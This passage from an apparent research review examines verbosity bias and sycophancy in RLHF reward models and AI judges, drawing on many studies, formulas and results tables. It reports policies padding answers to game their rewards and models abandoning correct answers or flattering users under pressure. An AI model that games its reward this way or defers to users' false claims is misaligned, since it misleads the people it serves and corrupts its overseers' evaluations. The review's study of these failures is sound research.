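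Many of these experiments use AI judges to assess whether tuning helped. If the judges also give longer answers higher scores, they will count padding as an improvement.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared AI judges with people on Anthropic's conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of bias is the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

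$$P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

It was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. Zero would mean that the judge agreed with people equally often in both cases.

This measure can be well above zero even for an unbiased judge. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and people pick the better answer 75% of the time regardless of length, they will choose the shorter answer in 40% of pairs. A perfect judge would disagree with 44% of those choices and with 12.5% of their choices of a longer answer, a difference of 0.31. GPT-4's score is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the human labels are reliable.

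Newer AI judges still favour longer summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four AI judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, then compared the summaries in pairs. In pairs where a judge picked a winner, the longer summary won about 74% of the time, although winners averaged only 13 to 14 words longer than losers.

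That average understates the typical difference in length, because cases in which the shorter summary won count as negative. If the judges favoured the longer summary equally often whatever the difference in length, the typical difference would be about 28 words, which is still only one or two sentences.

The researchers then required each summary to be within about 10% of a target length, which was a tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words and sent the summary back for revision until it met the limit. Winning summaries were only about one word longer than losing ones, and the longer summary won 57% of decided pairs. The correlation between the length difference and the verdict fell from 0.25 to 0.16.

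When the two summaries were nearly equal in length, the judges became very sensitive to their order. If the judges had to pick one, swapping the order reversed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. The judges may have decided many of the original comparisons by length because the summaries were otherwise so alike.

The study has no human labels, so it can't establish how often the longer summary was better. The revisions may have removed useful facts as well as unnecessary words, so the drop from 74% to 57% could reflect the loss of those facts as well as any bias towards length.

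### Longer answers in recent training runs

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same policies with AI judges and human raters, who reached opposite conclusions. The researchers tuned a 3-billion-parameter model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The prompts included Reddit questions and general writing tasks, and the instructions asked for concise answers.

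In one run, the reward came from a general reward model trained on 80,000 preference pairs. By step 60, the policy was writing up to the 1,024-token limit. In another run, the reward came from PrefBERT, a much smaller model that the team had trained to rate an answer against a reference answer.

| Policy | Average words | GPT-4's rating (1 to 5) | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
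| Tuned with the general reward model | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| Tuned with PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

GPT-4 rated the 710-word answers slightly above the PrefBERT policy's, but people rated them well below the model's answers before any tuning. This is the clearest case here of a policy scoring well with its reward model and an AI judge while giving answers that people like less.

The human evaluation has some weaknesses. The raters were four of the paper's authors, and although they didn't see the models' names, a 710-word answer is easy to recognise. They found the long answers incomplete, probably in part because many were cut off at the length limit, so the low ratings may not be due to padding alone. When the raters ranked the answers, the long ones had a slightly higher overall win rate than the untuned model's (14.8% against 12.6%), which contradicts the ratings.

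The problem persists with newer policies and reward models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* trained Qwen3 policies with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, released in 2025. On one chat benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers grew from 1,139 tokens to 2,374, and its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. On a second benchmark, its answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993, but its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

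*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of building a company's in-house model, describes a clear case of padding. When the developers used GRPO with only the reward model's score, the policy learned to add its own questions to its answers and then answer them. The reward rose, but the policy drifted so far from its starting point that the developers considered the training useless.

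In some recent training runs, answers have grown to lengths typical of reports. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained policies on professional questions in law and finance, with AI models grading the answers. Average length grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, whichever model did the grading. The training had no effective penalty for drift, and the paper acknowledges that its data can't separate useful elaboration from padding. In another of its runs, the average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

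Length can also fall without such a collapse. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median answer became shorter as two models trained on rewards for answers that a program could check. *Cliff* (2026) offers an explanation for rewards of this kind. GRPO gives each answer an advantage $A_i$, which is positive for correct answers and negative for incorrect ones whenever a group contains both. If every token in an answer receives that advantage, the net pressure on length is

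$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\ell_i = N\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\left(\bar \ell_{\text{correct}} - \bar \ell_{\text{incorrect}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of answers in the group, $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$, $p$ is the share of correct answers, and the last two terms are the average lengths of correct and incorrect answers. GRPO lengthens answers only if the correct ones are longer on average. This is the covariance theorem again, applied to a single group of samples. Some versions of GRPO divide each answer's contribution by its length, and the formula does not cover those.

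The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. That may be right for learned rewards, but it doesn't mean every long answer is an exploit.

### Telling padding from useful detail

People often want detail, so a good reward model should sometimes prefer longer answers. Saito and colleagues contrast length in this respect with gender and race, which should not influence a judgement at all. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) adds that open-ended tasks have no threshold at which an answer becomes correct, and that the better answers may need quite different lengths.

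In an example from Singhal and colleagues, a model's response after PPO was longer and contained a correct answer, a partly useful explanation and some padding. Asked which of four mixtures a magnet could separate, the untuned model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added several sentences on why a magnet can't sort glass, cups, or sand and salt.

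The comparison within length bands shows how much of the reward gain came with a change in length, but it doesn't distinguish a valuable paragraph from an empty one.

A cleaner method is to lengthen an answer without adding information. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers repeated some of the items in answers that contained lists. The repetition had no value, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 wrongly preferred the longer version more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. Real padding is rarely so crude, which limits the test. The lawyers' study reversed the lengths using more natural text, but the rewriting could also have added useful analysis.

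Another approach is to train the same model with and without a restraint on length and compare the results. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a restrained version of the 4-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary version's score on the first chat benchmark with 1,377 tokens instead of 2,374, so the extra length was unnecessary as far as that benchmark can measure.

The same comparison gave a different result in *How2Everything* (2026), which trained models to write step-by-step instructions. One model averaged 98 tokens and scored 43.5 when trained with a reward for staying near the length of a reference answer, compared with 130 tokens and a score of 54.4 when trained without that reward. The paper treats the longer answers as verbosity hacking, but the extra 32 tokens might have supplied missing detail. The score can't distinguish between these explanations because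 the model was trained to maximise it.

Counting the claims in an answer gives more direct evidence. An answer that doubles in length but makes the same number of claims has become wordier. If the claims double too, the answer has more content, which a judge can check for truth and relevance.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, counted claims while training a model on medical and scientific questions. The reward came from an AI judge that checked each answer against a rubric. As training went on, the answers became much longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. More claims will normally bring more errors even if accuracy stays the same, so the team also had three strong AI judges rate the medical answers on five qualities, without the rubric and on a scale of 1 to 7:

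| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The same judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. So the added text had some substance, but much of it was wrong or irrelevant.

The rubrics help explain why. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Adding a claim could easily earn points and rarely lost any. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by retraining the model with a different balance of criteria.

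## Experiments on agreement with the user

The reward model was often the main cause of longer answers in the experiments on length, but the cause of sycophancy is less clear. People and reward models somewhat favour answers that match the user's views, but they usually prefer a well-explained correction to agreement with a mistake. Models also agree readily with users before any preference training.

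### What people and a reward model preferred

Much of this research builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

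The developers of all five assistants had used human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 preference pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how each feature affected people's choices. It predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did.

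With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, though even a few points can matter a great deal under strong optimisation pressure. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped. But matching the user includes much more than endorsing their errors. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, an answer without meat is better because it matches their preferences. The regression therefore doesn't measure how often people rewarded agreement with something false.

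For a more direct test, the team collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that heat and temperature are the same thing. They compared a persuasive endorsement of each one with a bare correction and with a correction that explained the mistake. Claude 2's reward model scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement above the explained correction 45% of the time.

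The 95% figure may partly reflect a preference for explanations, because the bare corrections gave no reasons. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but the endorsements still had an advantage. The researchers sampled 4,096 versions of each endorsement and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest, but they didn't select the corrections this way. The result therefore shows more about how a reward model scores very persuasive falsehoods than about how often ordinary agreement scores higher than a correction.

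Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each response endorsing a misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the test didn't capture any pleasure people take in having their own beliefs confirmed.

### What optimisation did to sycophancy

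Sharma and colleagues then measured how sycophancy changed under optimisation pressure. They used best-of-N sampling, generating up to 32 answers per prompt and selecting the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. As N increased, the selected answers accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They also repeated fewer of the user's mistakes when the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet.

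During reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Claude 2 became more likely to repeat a user's wrong attribution of a poem and to adjust its feedback to the user's taste. In a similar test, an older Anthropic model gave more biased feedback and accepted more wrong suggestions as training went on, but showed no clear trend on the poems.

Claude 2's reward model reduced repeated mistakes under best-of-N sampling, but they became more common during reinforcement learning. The two experiments used different starting models, prompts and amounts of optimisation pressure, any of which could explain the opposite results.

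The reward model could also detect sycophancy better than its usual scores indicated. When the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers.

A harder test sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, no truthful answer was available about 25% of the time, so even a perfect judge of truthfulness would have picked a sycophantic one. Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. This means that when a truthful answer was available, it failed to pick it about two thirds of the time (50 of every 75 cases).

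### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward tilt directly, using factual questions from the same Anthropic test. In each prompt, the user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's previous one. For example, one user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and said they thought it could. The researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting them for each prompt. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

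The tilt favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction. Light optimisation against these reward models should make a policy less sycophantic on those prompts.

The researchers tested this prediction with best-of-N, sampling from a language model that had not written any of the original answers. A larger N increased agreement with the user on prompts with a positive tilt and reduced it on prompts with a negative tilt. The tilt was therefore a property of the reward model that carried over to another model's answers.

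They also compared a public model before and after training with PPO. The PPO version agreed with users more often overall. This can happen even if the reward favours correction on most prompts, because large increases in agreement on a minority of prompts can outweigh small decreases on the rest. Suppose the tilt is negative on 65% of prompts, where agreement falls from 5% to 2%, and positive on the other 35%, where it rises from 30% to 54%. Overall agreement then increases from about 14% to 20%. The PPO model's developers may also have used a reward model with a different tilt.

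The instructions used to produce answers that support the user may also have made them sound more encouraging or confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. Some prompts don't contain a false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The paper's list of prompt templates also includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer. If the 30% to 40% includes such prompts, some of the positive tilt may be harmless or even favour accurate answers.

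### Before and after preference training

Sycophancy also appears in models without preference training. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) reported that larger models tended to agree more with users' stated opinions. According to a summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large models did this straight after pretraining, and RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency.

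*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints (copies saved after each stage of training) of three open models to find out when sycophancy develops. After pretraining, each model went through instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good answers, and then preference training with DPO or a close variant.

The team used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The opinion test, from Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model takes the user's side on subjects such as politics and philosophy, where 50% would be neutral. The advice test comes from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and measures behaviour such as validating the user's feelings and accepting their assumptions.

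| Test | Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
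| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Between pretraining and the end of instruction tuning, scores fell on SycEval and rose on the other two tests, with changes of 8 to 35 points. OLMo's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

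These results are strong evidence that sycophancy doesn't have to begin with preference training. They are weaker evidence about human preferences, because models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the instruction data. An open model could learn sycophancy from those examples before its own preference stage. All three models are small, and none of their preference stages used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human choices.

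Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it gave an answer matching the user's opinion and when it gave the opposite answer. The average difference is a direction in the model's internal representation. Adding this direction while the model wrote raised SmolLM3's sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, but raised OLMo's only from 27.2 to 28.0.

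The team then measured how strongly training examples activated this direction. Average activation was similar for instruction data and preference data in two of the three models, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples. The team concludes that instruction tuning exposes models to more sycophancy than preference tuning does.

However, DPO trains a model on the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so the number of examples is a poor measure of what the model learns. In all three models, preferred answers activated the direction more strongly on average than rejected ones, so the preference data did favour it. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun," so the direction may partly measure a friendly tone.

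Preference training played a larger role in another study of OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's sycophancy emerged during DPO, and that six related training methods produced at least as much sycophancy. OLMo was also the only model in the table whose scores rose on all three tests during preference training, so the studies agree on the direction of the change but not on its importance.

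Blank and colleagues attribute the effect to a teacher model whose sycophancy passes to the student through preference pairs that look neutral. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference. If this explanation is right, preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when no human judge favoured agreement.

### Why checkpoint studies disagree

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from counting only changed answers. Yao and colleagues argue that this count mixes up how strongly a suggestion influences a model with how firmly the model held its answer. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families on multiple-choice questions and measured the model's lead, the log of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the answer the user suggests. The effect of the suggestion is then

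$$\text{push} = \text{lead before} - \text{lead after}$$

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a lead of 2.1 in natural log probability. After the suggestion, the probabilities are 50% and 40%, and the lead is 0.2. The suggestion has pushed the lead down by 1.9, but the model's answer hasn't changed. A model that started at 98% and 0.5% has a lead of 5.3, so the same push would leave a lead of 3.4, and the model would still strongly favor its own answer.

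Post-training made the lead roughly 2 to 20 times as large, so a tuned model could change its answer less often while giving the user's suggestion just as much weight. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Ten comparisons tested which of two types of suggestion had more influence, such as a professor's statement or an unreliable stranger's. The result was the same for the pretrained model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases.

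The pattern was different when the user objected to a correct answer in conversation without offering a reason or another answer. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every later checkpoint gave way more often than its pretrained version. The increase began with instruction tuning. Preference training then reduced the rate in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2, an earlier version of OLMo, the rate rose at every stage.

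Naming an alternative answer had a larger effect. When the user wrote "I think the answer is B" before the question, tuned models switched to the wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right. When the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered, the models switched on 61% to 100% of those questions.

These results seem to conflict with the high SycEval scores for pretrained models in the table. But the users in SycEval made up to four increasingly forceful objections, some with reasons and citations, and an AI judge graded free-text replies. Yao and colleagues used one short objection and read the probability of each answer letter directly. They also left out one pretrained model because it stopped answering with a letter. Pretrained models often don't behave like participants in a conversation, so the way researchers format the exchange can greatly affect the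 result.

### Do short factual tests predict long advice?

Most people asking for advice don't state a belief that a researcher can check. Cheng and colleagues built ELEPHANT for these cases. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face," or desired self-image, and measure four forms of it:

- validating the user's emotions or point of view;
- avoiding clear guidance;
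- accepting the user's framing of a situation;
- taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is.

On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of their answers, compared with 22% for people who answered the same questions. The models avoided direct guidance in 84% of answers, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed these three behaviors.

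Some of the gap ELEPHANT finds between models and people may be ordinary warmth rather than sycophancy. A model can sympathise with someone and then tell them they are wrong, and some of the human answers come from Reddit, where people can be blunt. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people tended to give higher sycophancy ratings to chatbots they saw as empathetic and as having an agreeable personality.

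The moral test is harder to explain this way. It uses 1,591 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the author not to be at fault, each paired with a version that GPT-4o rewrote from the other person's perspective. When asked for a one-word verdict, models cleared both people in 48% of pairs on average. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that favouring both sides requires inconsistent moral judgements.

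Since models also answered the same pairs in free text, this test allows a direct comparison of short verdicts and longer advice:

| Model | Cleared both people in a one-word verdict | Validated both in free text | Accepted both framings in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% | 74% |
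| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 56% | 70% |
| Average of all 11 models | 48% | 60% | 76% |

GPT-5 rarely cleared both people of blame, but it accepted both accounts of the conflict four times out of five. Across the 11 models, the one-word results correlate at roughly 0.5 with validation and 0.65 with accepted framing. Short verdicts therefore partly predict longer advice, but they are a poor substitute for testing it. The correlations are imprecise with so few models, and part of the mismatch comes from measuring different behaviour, since a model can validate someone's feelings without clearing them of blame.

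Factual tests seem to be a worse guide. Cheng and colleagues found GPT-4o highly sycophantic and Gemini the least sycophantic, the reverse of the SycEval paper's ranking. Between pretraining and the end of instruction tuning, all three open models improved on SycEval, but their sycophancy scores on advice rose by 27 to 35 points. A developer using only SycEval would have concluded that the models were becoming less sycophantic.

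Preference data only partly explain the advice results. In three datasets that included requests for advice, 38% of preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones, and 58% of preferred answers avoided direct guidance, compared with 54% of rejected ones. Preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing, either in these datasets or in Anthropic's data. Optimisation could amplify the small differences in validation and indirectness, but in the open models both behaviours rose sharply during instruction tuning. The pretrained models already commonly accepted the user's framing.

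Accepting a false framing is probably the greatest risk for reports, because everything that follows may depend on it. Yet the tests differ in how much a model has to write and in what counts as a failure:

| Test | What the model writes | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | One letter | Moving towards a wrong answer, or giving up a correct one |
| SycEval | Answers and replies to objections | Abandoning a correct answer |
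| Cheng and colleagues | Advice, or a one-word verdict | Excessive protection of the user's self-image |
| Sharma and colleagues, poems | An analysis of a poem | Repeating the wrong poet's name without correcting it |

Factual tests also need to check that a model still accepts valid corrections, because a model that never changed its answer would score very well on a test that included only wrong suggestions. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* uses multiple-choice questions to measure whether models accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones.

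According to Yao and colleagues, several studies found that models changed more of their answers when users objected repeatedly, in one case over as many as 25 turns. But a long conversation can consist entirely of short replies, so these tests don't show what happens when a model writes a single long answer.

The poem test is the closest to the case of a report written from a false premise, but it used only 15 poems and checked only which poet's name appeared. A similar test for reports could give a model the same research question with and without a false assumption. Judges would need to check whether the report corrected the assumption and whether its later conclusions still relied on it.

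## Whether length bias and sycophancy share a cause

RLHF can make a model more verbose and more likely to agree with users. If the two problems share a cause, one improvement in how people judge answers could reduce both. If they don't, developers have to measure and correct each one separately. Three hypotheses could explain the link, and more than one may be true.

The surface-cue hypothesis is that judges who can't easily verify an answer go by what is easy to see, so they favor long answers, which look thorough, and agreeable ones, which feel right. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly hypothesizes that training compresses many human values into a single score, which retains easily detected features such as verbosity and sycophancy. The survey does not test this hypothesis.

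According to the separate-bias hypothesis, the preferences for length and for agreement have different origins, and they grow together only because optimisation amplifies any trait that tends to come with a higher reward.

According to the concealment hypothesis, length bias and sycophancy are linked because a reader who would notice flattery or a mistake in a two-line answer may miss it on the sixth page of a report.

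| Hypothesis | Judges get more time or better evidence | Developers correct length bias alone | The same content takes up more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Both biases shrink | Sycophancy remains | Both biases grow, because checking costs more |
| Separate biases | The two may respond differently | Sycophancy remains | No general prediction |
| Concealment | Judges miss less, mainly in long text | Shorter answers make flattery easier to notice | Judges miss more errors and more flattery |

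Correcting length bias alone can't distinguish between the first two rows, because judges who rely on surface cues can still use other ones. A more informative test is whether the same judges show both biases and whether better checking reduces both.

### The same reward models on padding and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured length bias and sycophancy in four reward models trained on the same preference data. It also tested for bias toward lists, jargon and vague claims.

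The researchers built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add the trait, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting were likely to appear in both. To add length, they told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were mostly padding. For sycophancy, they used questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and GPT-4o validated the user's view and echoed their wording.

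Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the majority choice became the human verdict. The main measure is skew, the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with the trait:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,r(x_i, y_i^{\text{with}}) > r(x_i, y_i^{\text{without}})\,\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the reward model scores the version with the trait higher, and 0 otherwise. A second measure, miscalibration, is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose different versions.

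The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and people chose it in only 33.7%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 26.4% of pairs. For sycophancy, people chose the agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Despite these similar rates, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, which can happen when the two choose the agreeable version in different pairs.

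Much of that 40.6% could be noise in the human judgments. The paper scores agreement as 1 when all three people made the same choice and as two thirds when one disagreed. Three people picking at random between two answers would all agree a quarter of the time, giving an average score of 75%. The scores were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so even an excellent reward model could not have matched these majorities closely. People's preference for the shorter answer is more reliable, because random choices would rarely produce a one-to-two split between longer and shorter answers across the 89 length pairs with a clear majority.

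Three general language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

The two biases therefore didn't appear together. The reward models favoured padding far more than people did but favoured agreement about as much as people did, while the AI judges favoured agreement far more than people did. This fits the separate-bias hypothesis. The human results also fit the surface-cue hypothesis, since the answers were short enough to read in full and people favoured neither padding nor flattery. But if people didn't favour padding, the reward models' preference for length must have another source. One possible source is the process that Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest and Singhal and colleagues observed, in which a reward model turns a slight pattern in its training labels into a strong preference.

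The sycophancy pairs tested an agreeable manner more than the endorsement of false claims, so they don't measure the reward tilt. The instructions for adding and removing agreement also didn't ask for equal length, and validating someone's opinion usually takes extra words. Some of the apparent preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for longer answers, or a dislike of longer answers could have hidden a preference for agreement.

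### Retraining on deliberately flawed answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove each bias with extra training data. They took preference pairs in which neither answer had the trait and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, making 1,000 such pairs for length and 500 for sycophancy. Training on these pairs taught the reward model to prefer the original good answer to a worse one that was now also padded or flattering.

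| Trait | Change in skew (points) | 95% interval | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | −22.8 to 6.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

The retrained models chose the longer answer less often, and their average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The sycophancy results are too imprecise to show any effect. Miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection, since the reward models already chose flattery less often than people did.

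The published results don't show whether the models retrained on padded answers also became less sycophantic, because each single-trait correction was tested only on its own trait. A combined correction for length, jargon and vagueness lowered the length skew from 60.1% to 45.2%, but it left out sycophancy. The retraining also cut every text off at 512 tokens, so these results provide little evidence about reports.

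### Biases that run in opposite directions

Fein and colleagues compare the two biases more clearly, because they also tested the five reward models from their mathematics test for sycophancy. In the mathematics test, an unbiased model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one was concise or wordy. In the sycophancy test, a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion.

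| Reward model | Chose the concise correct answer | Chose the wordy correct answer | Difference (points) | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 63.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 30.8% |

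A model can be sycophantic without preferring length. Of the five models, only the oldest, DeBERTa, favoured wordiness, but all five often sided with a mistaken user. AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised wordiness most heavily and was almost as sycophantic as DeBERTa.

Of the five reward models, the two with the largest length effects, in either direction, were also the most sycophantic. Some reward models may generally be more influenced by features other than correctness, but with so few models the pattern could easily be chance.

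A reward model that penalises wordy mathematics may not penalise length in other kinds of answers. On RewardBench 2's broader range of requests, all five reward models gave higher rewards to longer answers on average, with rank correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations mix answers to different prompts, and longer answers may often have been better. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt, using general requests from another test, the average correlation was only about 0.10 in either direction.

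Reward models also respond to confidence, another surface cue. When a correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure", the five models chose it over a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The rate fell for all five, but much less for DeBERTa than for the others.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct these biases without retraining. They took the classifier's internal representation of each answer, a long list of numbers, and subtracted the average for concise correct answers from the average for wordy ones. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction $p$ that stands for wordiness. They then removed that direction from the representation $h$ of every new answer:

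$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the representation, $r = w \cdot h$, the effect on the reward is

$$r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The term $p \cdot h$ measures how wordy the answer is in the model's representation, and $w \cdot p$ is the change in reward per unit of that measure. Suppose $p \cdot h$ is 3 for a wordy answer and 1 for a concise one. If $w \cdot p$ is 0.5, the wordy answer gets a one-point bonus over the concise one, and if $w \cdot p$ is −0.5, it gets a one-point penalty. Removing the direction eliminates the bonus or penalty, so the same correction works on models with opposite biases.

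The correction worked well in mathematics. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on wordy correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones stayed around 82%. The correction made no significant difference to Skywork-Llama-8B, which had the smallest bias. DeBERTa's accuracy on wordy answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to guessing, so its high score had come from the answers' length rather than their correctness.

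The same method failed for sycophancy. The researchers built a direction from answers that accepted or rejected the user's suggestion, then removed that direction. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B then preferred the user's wrong answer 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But when the reward model was wrong and the user was right, it preferred the user's answer only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. On the mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the user's wrong answer 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%.

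Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is more complex than length bias, because agreement with the user is hard to separate from information the reward model needs. This is further evidence that the two biases work differently inside a reward model, though some of the contrast may come from the tests. The length direction came from pairs in which both answers were correct, so wordiness carried no useful information. But users are often right, so their suggestions are useful evidence about which answer is correct. When a user requests a detailed report, length might be just as hard to separate from quality.

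### When pressure moves to another trait

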